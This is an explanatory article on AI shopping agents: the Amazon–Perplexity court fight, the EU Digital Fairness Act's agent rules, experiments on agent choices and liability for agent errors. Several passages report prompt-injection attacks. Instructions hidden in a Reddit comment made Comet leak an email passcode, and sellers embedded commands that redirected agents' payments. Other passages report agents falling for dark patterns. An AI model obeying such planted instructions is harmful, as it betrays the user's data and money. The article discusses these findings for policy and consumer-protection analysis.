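On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The time Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block Comet counted towards the $5,000 in losses Amazon had to show.

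Chesney followed a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Power Ventures had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts, but it kept doing so after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared it to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank doesn't have to let that person in just because the friend gave permission.

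Chesney delayed her order for a week. Before that week ended, the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold until the appeal is over, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### Who "accesses" Amazon?

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4 without deciding whether Perplexity had authorisation. The three judges thought Amazon would probably fail to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) traces how the judges understood the technology:

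1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a product.
4. The Assistant carries it out, and the browser requests the next page.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Amazon replied that Perplexity was still using the Assistant to access its site. The judges held instead that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as stating that "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".

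Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle whose tool it is. A user might type only "find me a cheap coffee grinder" and leave Perplexity's servers to choose the shop, the product and every click. It is then a little strained to say that only the user entered Amazon's site.

The judges had better reasons for caution. Courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even in a civil suit. If Perplexity had broken the CFAA, customers who asked the Assistant to shop might also have committed a crime by helping Perplexity, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

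Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. The judges thought shoppers who had a bad experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen, and found little evidence of a security threat. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the opinion's conclusion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

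The ruling may encourage companies to design agents that work through a browser on the customer's computer. Suppose two agents buy the same grinder for the same customer, one through a browser on the customer's laptop and the other through a browser on its provider's servers. The difference matters little to Amazon or the customer, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might not protect the second provider, because its computers contact Amazon directly. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid such connections.

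### What Amazon can still do

Perplexity did not win a right to enter Amazon's store. The court wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it limited its opinion to the meaning of "access" on the evidence before it. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether a developer could be responsible for its agent under other laws. The result might also differ for a more autonomous agent. Amazon can still block agents by technical means.

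Amazon may also regulate access through its terms of service for users, as a footnote in the opinion confirms. But those terms bind the customers who use agents, not companies like Perplexity, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon could close a customer's account for using Comet, or even sue the customer, but it has obvious reasons not to punish people who are trying to buy from it.

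Amazon may therefore prefer to accuse providers of inducing customers to break their contracts with it. It could also claim trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with its servers. California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer system or impair its functioning, and one agent buying a coffee grinder does neither.

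In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. Goldman suggests Amazon might likewise win under a different law. He also worries that clearing the provider leaves its users exposed to lawsuits.

### From Comet to Muse

On August 18, according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and on September 10 the court left the August ruling in place. The case then returned to Chesney's court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also uses the complaint to accuse Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a claim that server evidence contradicts. The August ruling depended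 on the judges' description of how Perplexity's servers behave, so it may not help Perplexity much if Amazon can prove that description wrong.

A day earlier, Amazon had started blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that login details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

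Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

### Security, advertising and choice

Amazon's security concern has some basis, even though its evidence did not persuade the Ninth Circuit. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. The Assistant followed the instructions, opened the user's email and gave away a one-time passcode. Someone could plant similar instructions in a product review. A shop that can't tell agents from people also has a harder time spotting fraud, because an agent using a password with a customer's permission may look much like a thief who stole it.

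Amazon also has a large financial interest in having people visit its site. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. The article quotes Perplexity's argument that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see those advertisements. But advertisers have a legitimate complaint. If ten sellers each pay $1 when someone clicks on their listing, and an agent opens all ten listings to compare them, the sellers have paid a total of $10 to reach a program. Amazon said it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's traffic.

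On the other side, shoppers have an interest in choosing their tools and finding lower prices, and the provider has an interest in competing. Perplexity argued in its April appeal brief that Chesney's order would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the browser maker Mozilla and others made a similar argument about competition in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs, so the case matters to businesses other than Amazon.

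Requiring agents to identify themselves would address many of Amazon's concerns. A shop could then exclude agents' clicks from advertisers' bills, ask for an extra check before an agent pays, and investigate when one misbehaves. But if the shop may also refuse any agent it recognizes, agents that identify themselves honestly will be the easiest to block. The requirement would be fairer if shops could turn agents away only for stated reasons, such as a security flaw.

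### Ten thousand polite shoppers

Most of the dispute is about what one agent does in one account, but identification would also help with harm that many agents cause together. Suppose 10,000 collectors each tell an agent to buy a new sneaker if the price falls below $300, and each agent checks the price once a minute. The agents would load 14.4 million pages a day, compared with 20,000 if the collectors checked by hand twice a day. When the price drops to $299, all 10,000 agents try to buy within a minute, and if the shop has 500 pairs, 9,500 fail.

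None of these agents has done anything wrong, and each has its user's permission. The Ninth Circuit's answer about who accesses the site does not solve this problem. A shop that could recognize the agents might send them price alerts, so that they didn't need to keep checking, and put their orders in a queue. Congress addressed one version of the problem in 2016, when it banned using software to get around limits on how many tickets one buyer can purchase, but the ban does not apply to sneakers.

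### When only the shop's own agent can get in

If marketplaces exclude outside agents, shoppers who want an agent will have to use the marketplace's own. Amazon already offers AI shopping assistants, and one feature, Buy for Me, purchases products from other companies' websites for Amazon customers. Amazon lets those companies opt out, which is consistent with its demand that Perplexity respect a shop's decision about whether to allow agents. But few small shops can afford to lose those sales.

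Suppose a shopper asks for a good coffee grinder for under $80. An outside agent might find one for $55 at a small shop, while Amazon's agent might recommend a sponsored one for $74, with a label disclosing the payment. A shopper who buys the sponsored grinder pays $19 more than necessary. The sale would still break no rule about mandates, disclosure or faulty goods, because the purchase is within the mandate, the label is accurate and the grinder works.

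Access therefore affects how well other rules work. A duty to act in the user's interest is much easier to enforce when a dissatisfied user can switch to another agent. Liability rules also depend on records, and if a marketplace allowed only its own agent, one company would sell the goods or host the seller, provide the agent and keep the logs. By choosing which agents to admit, Amazon would in effect run a private agent registry for its store.

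The effect would be less severe if agents could still read public pages. The March injunction covered only password-protected areas, so Comet could have compared prices and left the customer to check out by hand. Shoppers can also use their agents at other shops that admit them. But a marketplace that blocks an agent from its whole site stops it from comparing prices there as well as checking out, and US antitrust law rarely forces a company to deal with a rival.

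### Proposals for a right to bring an agent

Wu (2026), a lawyer writing for a Harvard law and technology journal, proposes that courts presume an agent is authorised when it acts on a user's instructions. That presumption would reverse Chesney's approach, but because it would apply under the CFAA, it would not stop a shop from blocking agents by technical means.

The ACCESS Act, a US Senate bill first introduced in 2019, would have required platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users to let people delegate control of their accounts to an outside agent. The agent would have had to register with the FTC. The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with social networks, and Congress never passed it.

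EU law has a similar right, but only for some services. The Digital Markets Act requires Amazon to share a customer's data continuously with a company the customer has authorised. This covers information such as past orders, but not placing new ones.

Banking offers the closest working model. Since 2019, EU banks have had to let licensed companies view a customer's payment account or start a payment from it, if the customer agrees. The companies must identify themselves to the bank with a digital certificate. The bank may refuse them only for objective reasons, such as suspected fraud, and must report those reasons to its regulator. A similar rule for shops would give Perplexity the access it wants and require its agent to identify itself, as Amazon wants. It would also need a licensing system for agents, and someone to decide whether a shop's security objection is genuine. Banks and payment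 companies have argued for years about slow or unreliable connections, and a marketplace would have even less reason than a bank to make the connections work well if it lost advertising income with every agent it admitted.

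## The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act and shopping agents

A shopping agent with access to every shop may still choose badly, or choose whatever earns its provider the most. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law, the Digital Fairness Act, that would set out what an agent's provider owes the consumer who uses it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on a text before it becomes law, and they could change any of its details.

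The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100, would replace a 2005 directive that bans misleading and aggressive selling. Each country applies that directive through its own legislation, so there are 27 versions. The Act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly throughout the EU. The Commission wants to enforce consumer law itself in some cases, which it can do only if the rules apply directly.

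Articles 26 and 27 deal with agents. Most of the new rules cover other subjects, such as influencers, addictive apps and "dark patterns", which are designs that trick or pressure users.

### What a provider would have to offer

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without a person having to intervene. An agent that asks before every purchase is still covered, because the definition depends on what the software can do. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), the proposal's introductory notes confirm this. A chatbot that only recommends products seems to fall outside the definition.

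The definition doesn't mention AI. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš reports another law firm's view that it could therefore cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. The same duties might apply to a program that reorders coffee beans every four weeks and to an agent running on the newest AI model.

Article 26 applies to any business that makes such a system available to consumers, whether it is a shop with its own assistant or an independent company whose agent buys from many shops. When consumers first use the agent, they must actively choose one of three settings:

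- they confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- they confirm only contracts that meet criteria they set, such as a price above a certain amount;
- they confirm nothing, and the agent buys by itself.

They can change the setting at any time, and the provider must send them a lasting record of their choice. Consumers keep all their rights when they use an agent, even with the third setting. A buyer could still cancel within the 14 days that EU law allows for most online purchases.

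Article 26 does not apply to financial services, so it would not cover an agent that buys shares. If a shopping agent accepts a shop's offer of credit, it probably makes two contracts, one for the purchase and one for the credit, and the user's settings would have legal force only for the purchase.

Breaking any of these rules would count as an unfair practice in itself, so a regulator would not have to show that anyone was misled. For infringements widespread across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, countries must allow fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For example, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, including €100 million in those countries, could face a fine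 of up to €60 million from the Commission, but only up to €4 million from a national authority with the minimum powers.

The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, a short period according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The negotiations will take longer than that. Under the timetable, the whole law would be binding by 2030 at the latest, according to Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert reactions.

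### One coffee grinder, three settings

Suppose a shopper in Lyon asks an agent for a good coffee grinder under €80. The table shows what happens if the agent chooses a €55 grinder, a €74 grinder, or a €74 grinder whose seller pays the agent's provider a commission. Under the second setting, the shopper has asked to confirm any purchase above €60.

| Setting | €55, no commission | €74, no commission | €74, with commission |
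|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | Asks | Asks | Discloses the commission and asks |
| Confirm above €60 | Buys | Asks | Discloses the commission and asks |
| Confirm nothing | Buys | Buys | Discloses the commission and asks |

When the agent asks because the user set it to, it must first show the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. The shopper then knows what the €74 grinder is and who sells it. But those facts don't include a similar grinder for €55, which the agent may have overlooked or rejected for a poor reason.

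### When the seller pays the provider

The last column of the table follows from Article 26(4)(b). If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the user's confirmation, whatever the setting. Legal 500 describes this as reserving autonomy for agents whose providers have no such conflict.

The proposal could change how companies charge for agents. An agent that earns a 4% commission on €3,000 of purchases a year brings in €120, the same as a subscription of €10 a month, but only the subscriber's agent could buy without asking. People who choose a free agent would have to approve purchases more often, although they would also have more reason to want to.

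Charging every participating shop the same 4% commission reduces a provider's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. The provider would still earn €2.96 on the €74 grinder, €2.20 on the €55 one, and nothing if the agent chose a shop outside the scheme. Requiring confirmation makes sense here, even if the conflict is milder than with a sponsored listing.

How the clause applies to a shop's own agent is less clear. A marketplace always benefits when its assistant recommends something the marketplace sells. If that counts as a conflict, the assistant must ask before every such purchase, and two of the three settings have no effect. If it doesn't, the agents with the strongest incentive to favour one seller get the most freedom. A sensible compromise would require confirmation when the marketplace earns more from the recommended product than from a close alternative, but regulators would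 need access to the marketplace's margins to check this.

Disclosure may also do less than lawmakers hope. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt a warning excused them. The people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to offset the increase. A shopper who reads "this seller pays us" also has trouble knowing how much to discount the recommendation, since they aren't told how much worse it is.

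The clause is therefore narrower than a duty to act in the user's interest. An agent that carelessly recommends a poor grinder has nothing to disclose. Regulators would have to test which products agents buy to find out whether the agents are loyal. One early set of tests, Loyal Agent Evals, includes 40 consumer scenarios.

### Consumer law that software can use

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, had considerable influence on the agent rules, and the Commission's impact assessment cites his work. In an August 2025 paper, he warned that the Act could be outdated from the start if it ignored agents (summarized in Tamim 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*).

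EU consumer law tries to protect buyers with information and web page design, and both methods assume a human reader. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (July 2026), Busch argues that this assumption fails in a different way for each method.

Requiring sellers to disclose information may work better when agents do the shopping. An agent can read everything sellers must disclose and pick out the few details that matter to its user, such as a guarantee that excludes a grinder's motor. The law could therefore require sellers to disclose more than it does now, in a form that software can process.

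Design rules may stop working when shopping agents don't use web pages. EU law requires an order button that mentions payment and now also an online function for withdrawing from a contract. Some agents click through ordinary web pages, but others exchange structured messages with a shop's computers, so a seller can't show them a button. Busch suggests an equivalent command that an agent could send to cancel a purchase. Busch also proposes eventually building consumer rights into the technical standards that shops and agents share, an approach called "compliance by protocol". If the standard required every offer to include the full price and the cancellation terms, an offer without them would fail.

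This could save regulators a lot of work, but that depends on who writes the standards. Technology companies have designed the main ones so far, and several of these standards are still competing. Busch favours waiting until it is clearer which will last before writing rules for them. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, though the views are Busch's own.

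Article 27 takes a small step in this direction by easing information duties when software acts for both the buyer and the seller. It makes sense to drop requirements about how information looks, because font size doesn't affect an agent. But Busch's argument is a reason to be wary of dropping the information itself. If a seller no longer has to state that the guarantee excludes the motor, even an excellent agent can't take that exclusion into account.

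Busch would also vary the rules by how involved the user is. When the user confirms each purchase, informing them at that moment may be enough. When nobody confirms, the agent has to be designed more safely from the start, and the law could require a fresh confirmation for expensive purchases or certain kinds of product. The three settings resemble this scheme, except that Article 26 mostly lets the user set the limits. Someone who chooses the third setting for groceries could also be allowing the agent to buy a €2,000 sofa.

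### First reactions

After the Commission published its proposal, Busch called it the biggest reform of EU consumer law in 20 years. Busch and colleagues welcomed the agent rules as a way to keep consumers in control of automated purchases, and thought they filled a gap in the EU's laws on AI and online platforms. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, and left open whether the proposal would give people who use agents good protection.

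Digital rights groups had concentrated on other parts of the law. EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), published before the proposal, recommended that websites respect automatic browser signals that a user refuses tracking. The idea partly resembles Busch's because software would exercise a right on the person's behalf, sparing them repeated clicks.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the law leaves too much to users. The article points to a rule that would let people switch off addictive features instead of requiring companies to leave them off by default. The rule could produce another version of the cookie banner, which EU websites show so often that people dismiss it without reading. The article doesn't assess the agent rules, but the same criticism applies to a shopping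 agent that asks for confirmation several times a day.

Consumer groups also wanted a strong law. Before the proposal came out, the European consumer organisation BEUC published *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a checklist for achieving meaningful change.

The costs to businesses would depend on their size. Downes (2026), in *Can You Regulate ‘Fairness’?*, summarizes a warning from the technology writer Mike Masnick that large companies would bend the rules to suit themselves, as they did with cookies. Downes doubts that this has to happen. But a large marketplace can more easily pay for new settings, records and disclosures than a start-up with one agent and a few thousand users.

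### Agents that take the first offer

None of these reactions addresses how well agents shop. The proposal relies on user confirmation, which makes sense only if users can recognize a bad choice. Experiments give some idea of the bad choices agents make.

In November 2025 Microsoft Research released *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which Gagan Bansal and colleagues let 100 customer agents deal with 300 business agents. The customers wanted things like a restaurant meal or a home repair. Each customer agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers knew how much each customer valued the right purchase, so they could measure the benefit:

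consumer welfare = value of what the customer got − price paid.

When the search worked perfectly and returned only suitable businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but they did worse with more realistic searches. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality.

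When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total welfare fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5, from 1,700 to 1,350 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4. The main promise of a shopping agent is that it can compare far more options than a person would, but most models still contacted only a few businesses, and Claude often contacted ones that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

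All these models have since had successors, and better ones may wait for more offers before choosing. A provider could also fix part of the problem without a better model by requiring the agent to collect, for example, five offers first, though Article 26 doesn't clearly require this.

### Eight products on a page

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues, tested agents that shopped from a page rather than negotiating like the Microsoft agents. The researchers built an imitation online shop that displayed eight products at a time, and asked agents based on different models to buy one. Over many trials, they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. If an agent bought a mouse pad more often when it was in the top row, the position must have caused the difference, because everything else varied independently of position.

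A product's position affected every model's choices, but the best position varied between models. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favour those with the shop's own endorsement, such as "Overall Pick". Like people, they favoured lower prices and better ratings, but these influenced some models much more than others. When another AI program made small changes to a product's description to appeal to the agents, the product's sales could rise considerably.

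The newer models in a later version of the study did better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but a product's position still affected their choices, even when they read the listings as plain text instead of viewing a page. Updating a model could also change which product it chose most often.

These habits give a marketplace a way to influence an outside agent without paying anyone. The marketplace can put its most profitable product in the position a popular model tends to choose from, and add an endorsement. The agent's provider receives no money, so it may have nothing to disclose under Article 26(4)(b). The ban on misleading practices could still apply if the endorsement is misleading, but putting an accurately labelled product in that position would break no obvious rule.

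Position bias is among the easier biases to correct. A provider can show the agent the same eight products in several orders and buy the one it chooses most often. This multiplies the computing cost of each purchase, but that cost is falling quickly.

### Tricks that work on software

Busch thought some tricks that work on people might not work on agents, such as countdown timers that pressure shoppers and buttons that shame them for declining an offer ("No thanks, I hate saving money"). He called this benefit plausible but unproven.

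Two experiments from the year before found that dark patterns often work on AI agents. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Phil Cuvin, Hao Zhu and Diyi Yang tested web agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns, 600 of them generated for the experiment and 100 taken from real websites. The dark patterns steered agents to the intended outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, so progress in AI alone may not solve the problem. Devin Ersoy and colleagues found a lower rate, 41%, when a site contained a single dark pattern. The experiments used different sites and agents, so neither rate is likely to be a reliable estimate for ordinary shopping.

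Sellers can also attack agents in ways that would not affect a person. In the Microsoft market, some businesses invented awards or claimed huge numbers of happy customers. Others used prompt injection, putting commands for the customer's agent into their messages, as Brave's researchers had done to Comet with a Reddit comment. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection. The invented awards and customers also worked on the small models.

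The proposal includes a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. A seller who hides a command in a product page manipulates the shopping agent, and the consumer never sees the command. A court might well decide that the seller has distorted the consumer's behaviour through the agent, since the consumer ends up with a different product. But Busch had listed the lack of protection for agents themselves among the most urgent gaps, and a sentence stating that the ban covers manipulation of agents would remove the doubt. The Commission could also add new tricks to the list of banned designs without new legislation, which would help because attackers often change their methods.

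### What a confirmation screen can catch

Confirmation works best when the mistake is visible on the screen. If the agent picks a pepper mill instead of a coffee grinder, or a dark pattern adds €12 of insurance to a €55 order, the user can see the error in the product name or the total. The user can also catch a successful prompt injection if the result is absurd, such as ten gift cards from an unknown seller.

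An approval screen is much less useful for catching an agent that took the first offer. Suppose the screen shows a well-reviewed grinder for €74, within the shopper's €80 limit. Everything on the screen is true, and the shopper approves without learning that the agent ignored a €55 grinder because its seller took four seconds longer to reply. To notice the mistake, the shopper would have to repeat the search that the agent was supposed to do for them. A screen that also listed two rejected alternatives and their prices would be more useful, provided the agent had found them.

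Users may also approve everything an agent asks them to. In 2022 a Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings, despite being a professional with a great deal at stake. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using its coding agent approved 93% of the actions it asked about. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but a person who has approved the last fifty requests is unlikely to study the next one closely.

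Suppose an agent makes 240 purchases a year for a household and gets one in 50 wrong, or about five a year. If the user must confirm every purchase but looks properly at only one confirmation screen in ten, they will catch about one mistake every two years and be interrupted 480 times in that period.

The second setting can make better use of the user's attention. Suppose 200 of the purchases cost an average of €20, the other 40 cost an average of €150, and only those 40 cost more than €50. A user who confirms only purchases above €50 would see 40 screens a year instead of 240, covering €6,000 of the €10,000 spent, and might read them because there are so few.

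A price limit for each purchase isn't enough, because a malfunctioning agent could buy something for €49 every hour and spend €1,176 in a day without asking the user for approval. The user also needs a limit on total spending, which is the same check ESMA expects when a trading algorithm splits an order. Article 26 lets users choose their own criteria, but most people will pick from the options the provider offers, so regulators should probably require providers to include a limit on total spending.

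The rule on conflicts of interest could make all this worse. A free agent that earns commission on nearly every purchase would have to ask the user nearly every time, even if the user chose not to be asked. The warning that a seller pays the provider would appear so often that it would soon be as familiar as a cookie notice. The warning would work better if commissions were rare, which may be the European Commission's aim.

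### When thousands of agents choose the same grinder

Confirmation also applies to only one purchase at a time. Suppose a marketplace sells eight similar grinders to 10,000 shoppers a month. If the shoppers divide their choices evenly, each grinder sells 1,250. Now suppose 4,000 of them start using agents built on one model that choose grinder A 70% of the time and spread the rest evenly across the other seven.

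| | Sales to people | Sales to agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinder A | 750 | 2,800 | 3,550 |
| Each of the other seven | 750 | about 171 | about 921 |

Grinder A's sales have almost tripled without any change in its price or quality. If the model's developer releases an update that picks grinder B more often, the two swap places. By then, A's maker may have hired staff and filled a warehouse.

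No single buyer has been obviously harmed, since all 4,000 users could have read their confirmation screens carefully and approved a good grinder. The harm falls on the makers of the other seven grinders, and later on shoppers if some of those makers give up and A's maker raises its price. But if grinder A really is the best, agents are rewarding quality more reliably than people did, and a rule that forced them to spread their purchases would make shoppers worse off. The experiments suggest that position and wording can also decide which product wins, and nobody could tell from sales figures alone whether A won for those reasons or because of its quality.

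Researchers could tell by testing the model as Allouah and colleagues did, moving the grinders around and rewriting their descriptions to see whether it still picks A. A developer could do this before each update, and a regulator could ask for the results. EU law already requires shops and marketplaces that rank search results to disclose the main factors behind the ranking, and Busch thinks this duty probably covers agents' recommendations too. But a provider that has never run such a test could honestly list price, ratings and reviews without knowing that its agent also favours the product second from the left.

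## Who pays when a purchasing agent makes a mistake

No law in force in the US, the EU or Britain deals specifically with purchases by AI agents, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants contest disputed card payments. When an agent buys the wrong thing, courts and banks have to apply older rules on contracts and payments. The Digital Fairness Act would let EU consumers choose when an agent must ask before buying, but national law would still decide whether a purchase binds them.

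Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight to Denver for up to $200, and the agent buys a non-refundable $480 ticket without asking. The user might try to recover the money from the airline, the card issuer, or the agent's provider. Different rules govern each claim, so a user with no case against the airline may still have one against the provider.

A user who notices the ticket quickly may not need any of them. Since 2012, US airlines have had to offer either a free 24-hour hold on a fare or a full refund within 24 hours of booking, if the customer books directly with the airline at least seven days before departure. The refund applies even to "non-refundable" tickets. In the EU, the 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not cover flights. The rest of the example assumes that the user notices the ticket three days later.

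### Does the ticket bind the user?

If a human assistant had bought the ticket, the employer would probably have to honour the purchase. Under the principle of apparent authority, a private limit of $200 doesn't bind an airline that reasonably believed the assistant could buy tickets. The employer could then try to recover the overspend from the assistant. A user whose software overspends could only try to recover the money from the provider.

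The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) probably leads to the same result between the user and the airline. Section 14 covers contracts between two programs. It applies to any "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without a person reviewing its actions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that shopping agents can probably bind their users to contracts.

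Under section 14 a contract can exist, but whether it is this user's contract depends on section 9, which attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' official comment gives the example of a computer programmed to order goods "within particular parameters". The user could argue that the $480 ticket was not their act because it was outside the parameters they set. That argument would probably fail, since the airline could not see the limit, and the user chose the agent and gave it a card.

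Section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, looks more promising. It lets an individual avoid the effect of an error if the other side's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, try to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A contract cannot remove this right. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the rule as one reason many agents still ask for confirmation.

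But section 10 covers an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", such as a traveller typing the wrong date on an airline's website. In the example, the user typed the limit correctly and the user's own agent made the mistake. An airline's checkout also normally shows the total before payment, which provides an opportunity to correct the error even if only software sees it.

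The user must then rely on the ordinary law of mistake. A buyer can usually cancel a contract over a one-sided mistake only if the seller caused it or had reason to know about it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An airline that receives a normal order at a normal fare has no reason to suspect a mistake.

Who pays for a mistake could change if agents send their limits with their orders. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, one signed record states what the user allowed and another states what the agent is buying, as FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains. If an airline's computer received a limit of $200 and sold a $480 ticket anyway, the user could argue that the airline should have known the purchase wasn't allowed. Some sellers might therefore prefer not to receive the limits unless card networks required them to check.

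### When the seller's software is at fault

The airline in the example has done nothing wrong, but a seller's own AI can also make mistakes. The best-known case of this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

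Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had negligently misled Moffatt and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

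The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the same reasoning would apply fairly easily if an airline's chatbot told a user's agent that the $480 ticket was refundable. Reliance would be harder to show, because Moffatt read the chatbot's answer and acted on it, while the airline could object that no person had read the answer given to the agent. A court that accepts the agent as the user's instrument for buying a ticket should probably also accept it for reading information about the ticket.

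*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA expects businesses to test their agents, have someone with suitable experience review what the agents do, and fix problems quickly, especially if an agent deals with many people.

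These duties apply to an agent's provider as well as to an airline. One of the CMA's examples is a service that uses an AI agent to find customers the cheapest deals. Its results should match what the customer asked for, and it should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. A $480 flight does not match a request with a $200 limit. But the CMA is more likely to act on a pattern of complaints than on a single one, so an individual user would usually have to make their own claim.

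### Did the user authorise the payment?

When a thief uses someone's card, US law makes the bank bear most of the loss. One of two federal regulations applies, depending on the type of card.

| | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts | Credit cards |
| When a payment is unauthorised | Someone else made it without actual authority, and the customer got no benefit | Someone else made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the customer got no benefit |
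| Most the customer can lose | $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and up to $500 if they report it later; no limit on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft | $50 |

Visa and Mastercard generally waive even the $50, so a user who can show that the payment was unauthorised will often pay nothing. Otherwise, the user will pay the full $480.

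Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives their card to someone else, such as a relative or co-worker, is fully liable if that person exceeds the limits the customer set. The liability lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. The commentary on Regulation Z has a similar rule for credit cards. A user who told the bank three days later would still be liable for this purchase, though not for any the agent made afterward.

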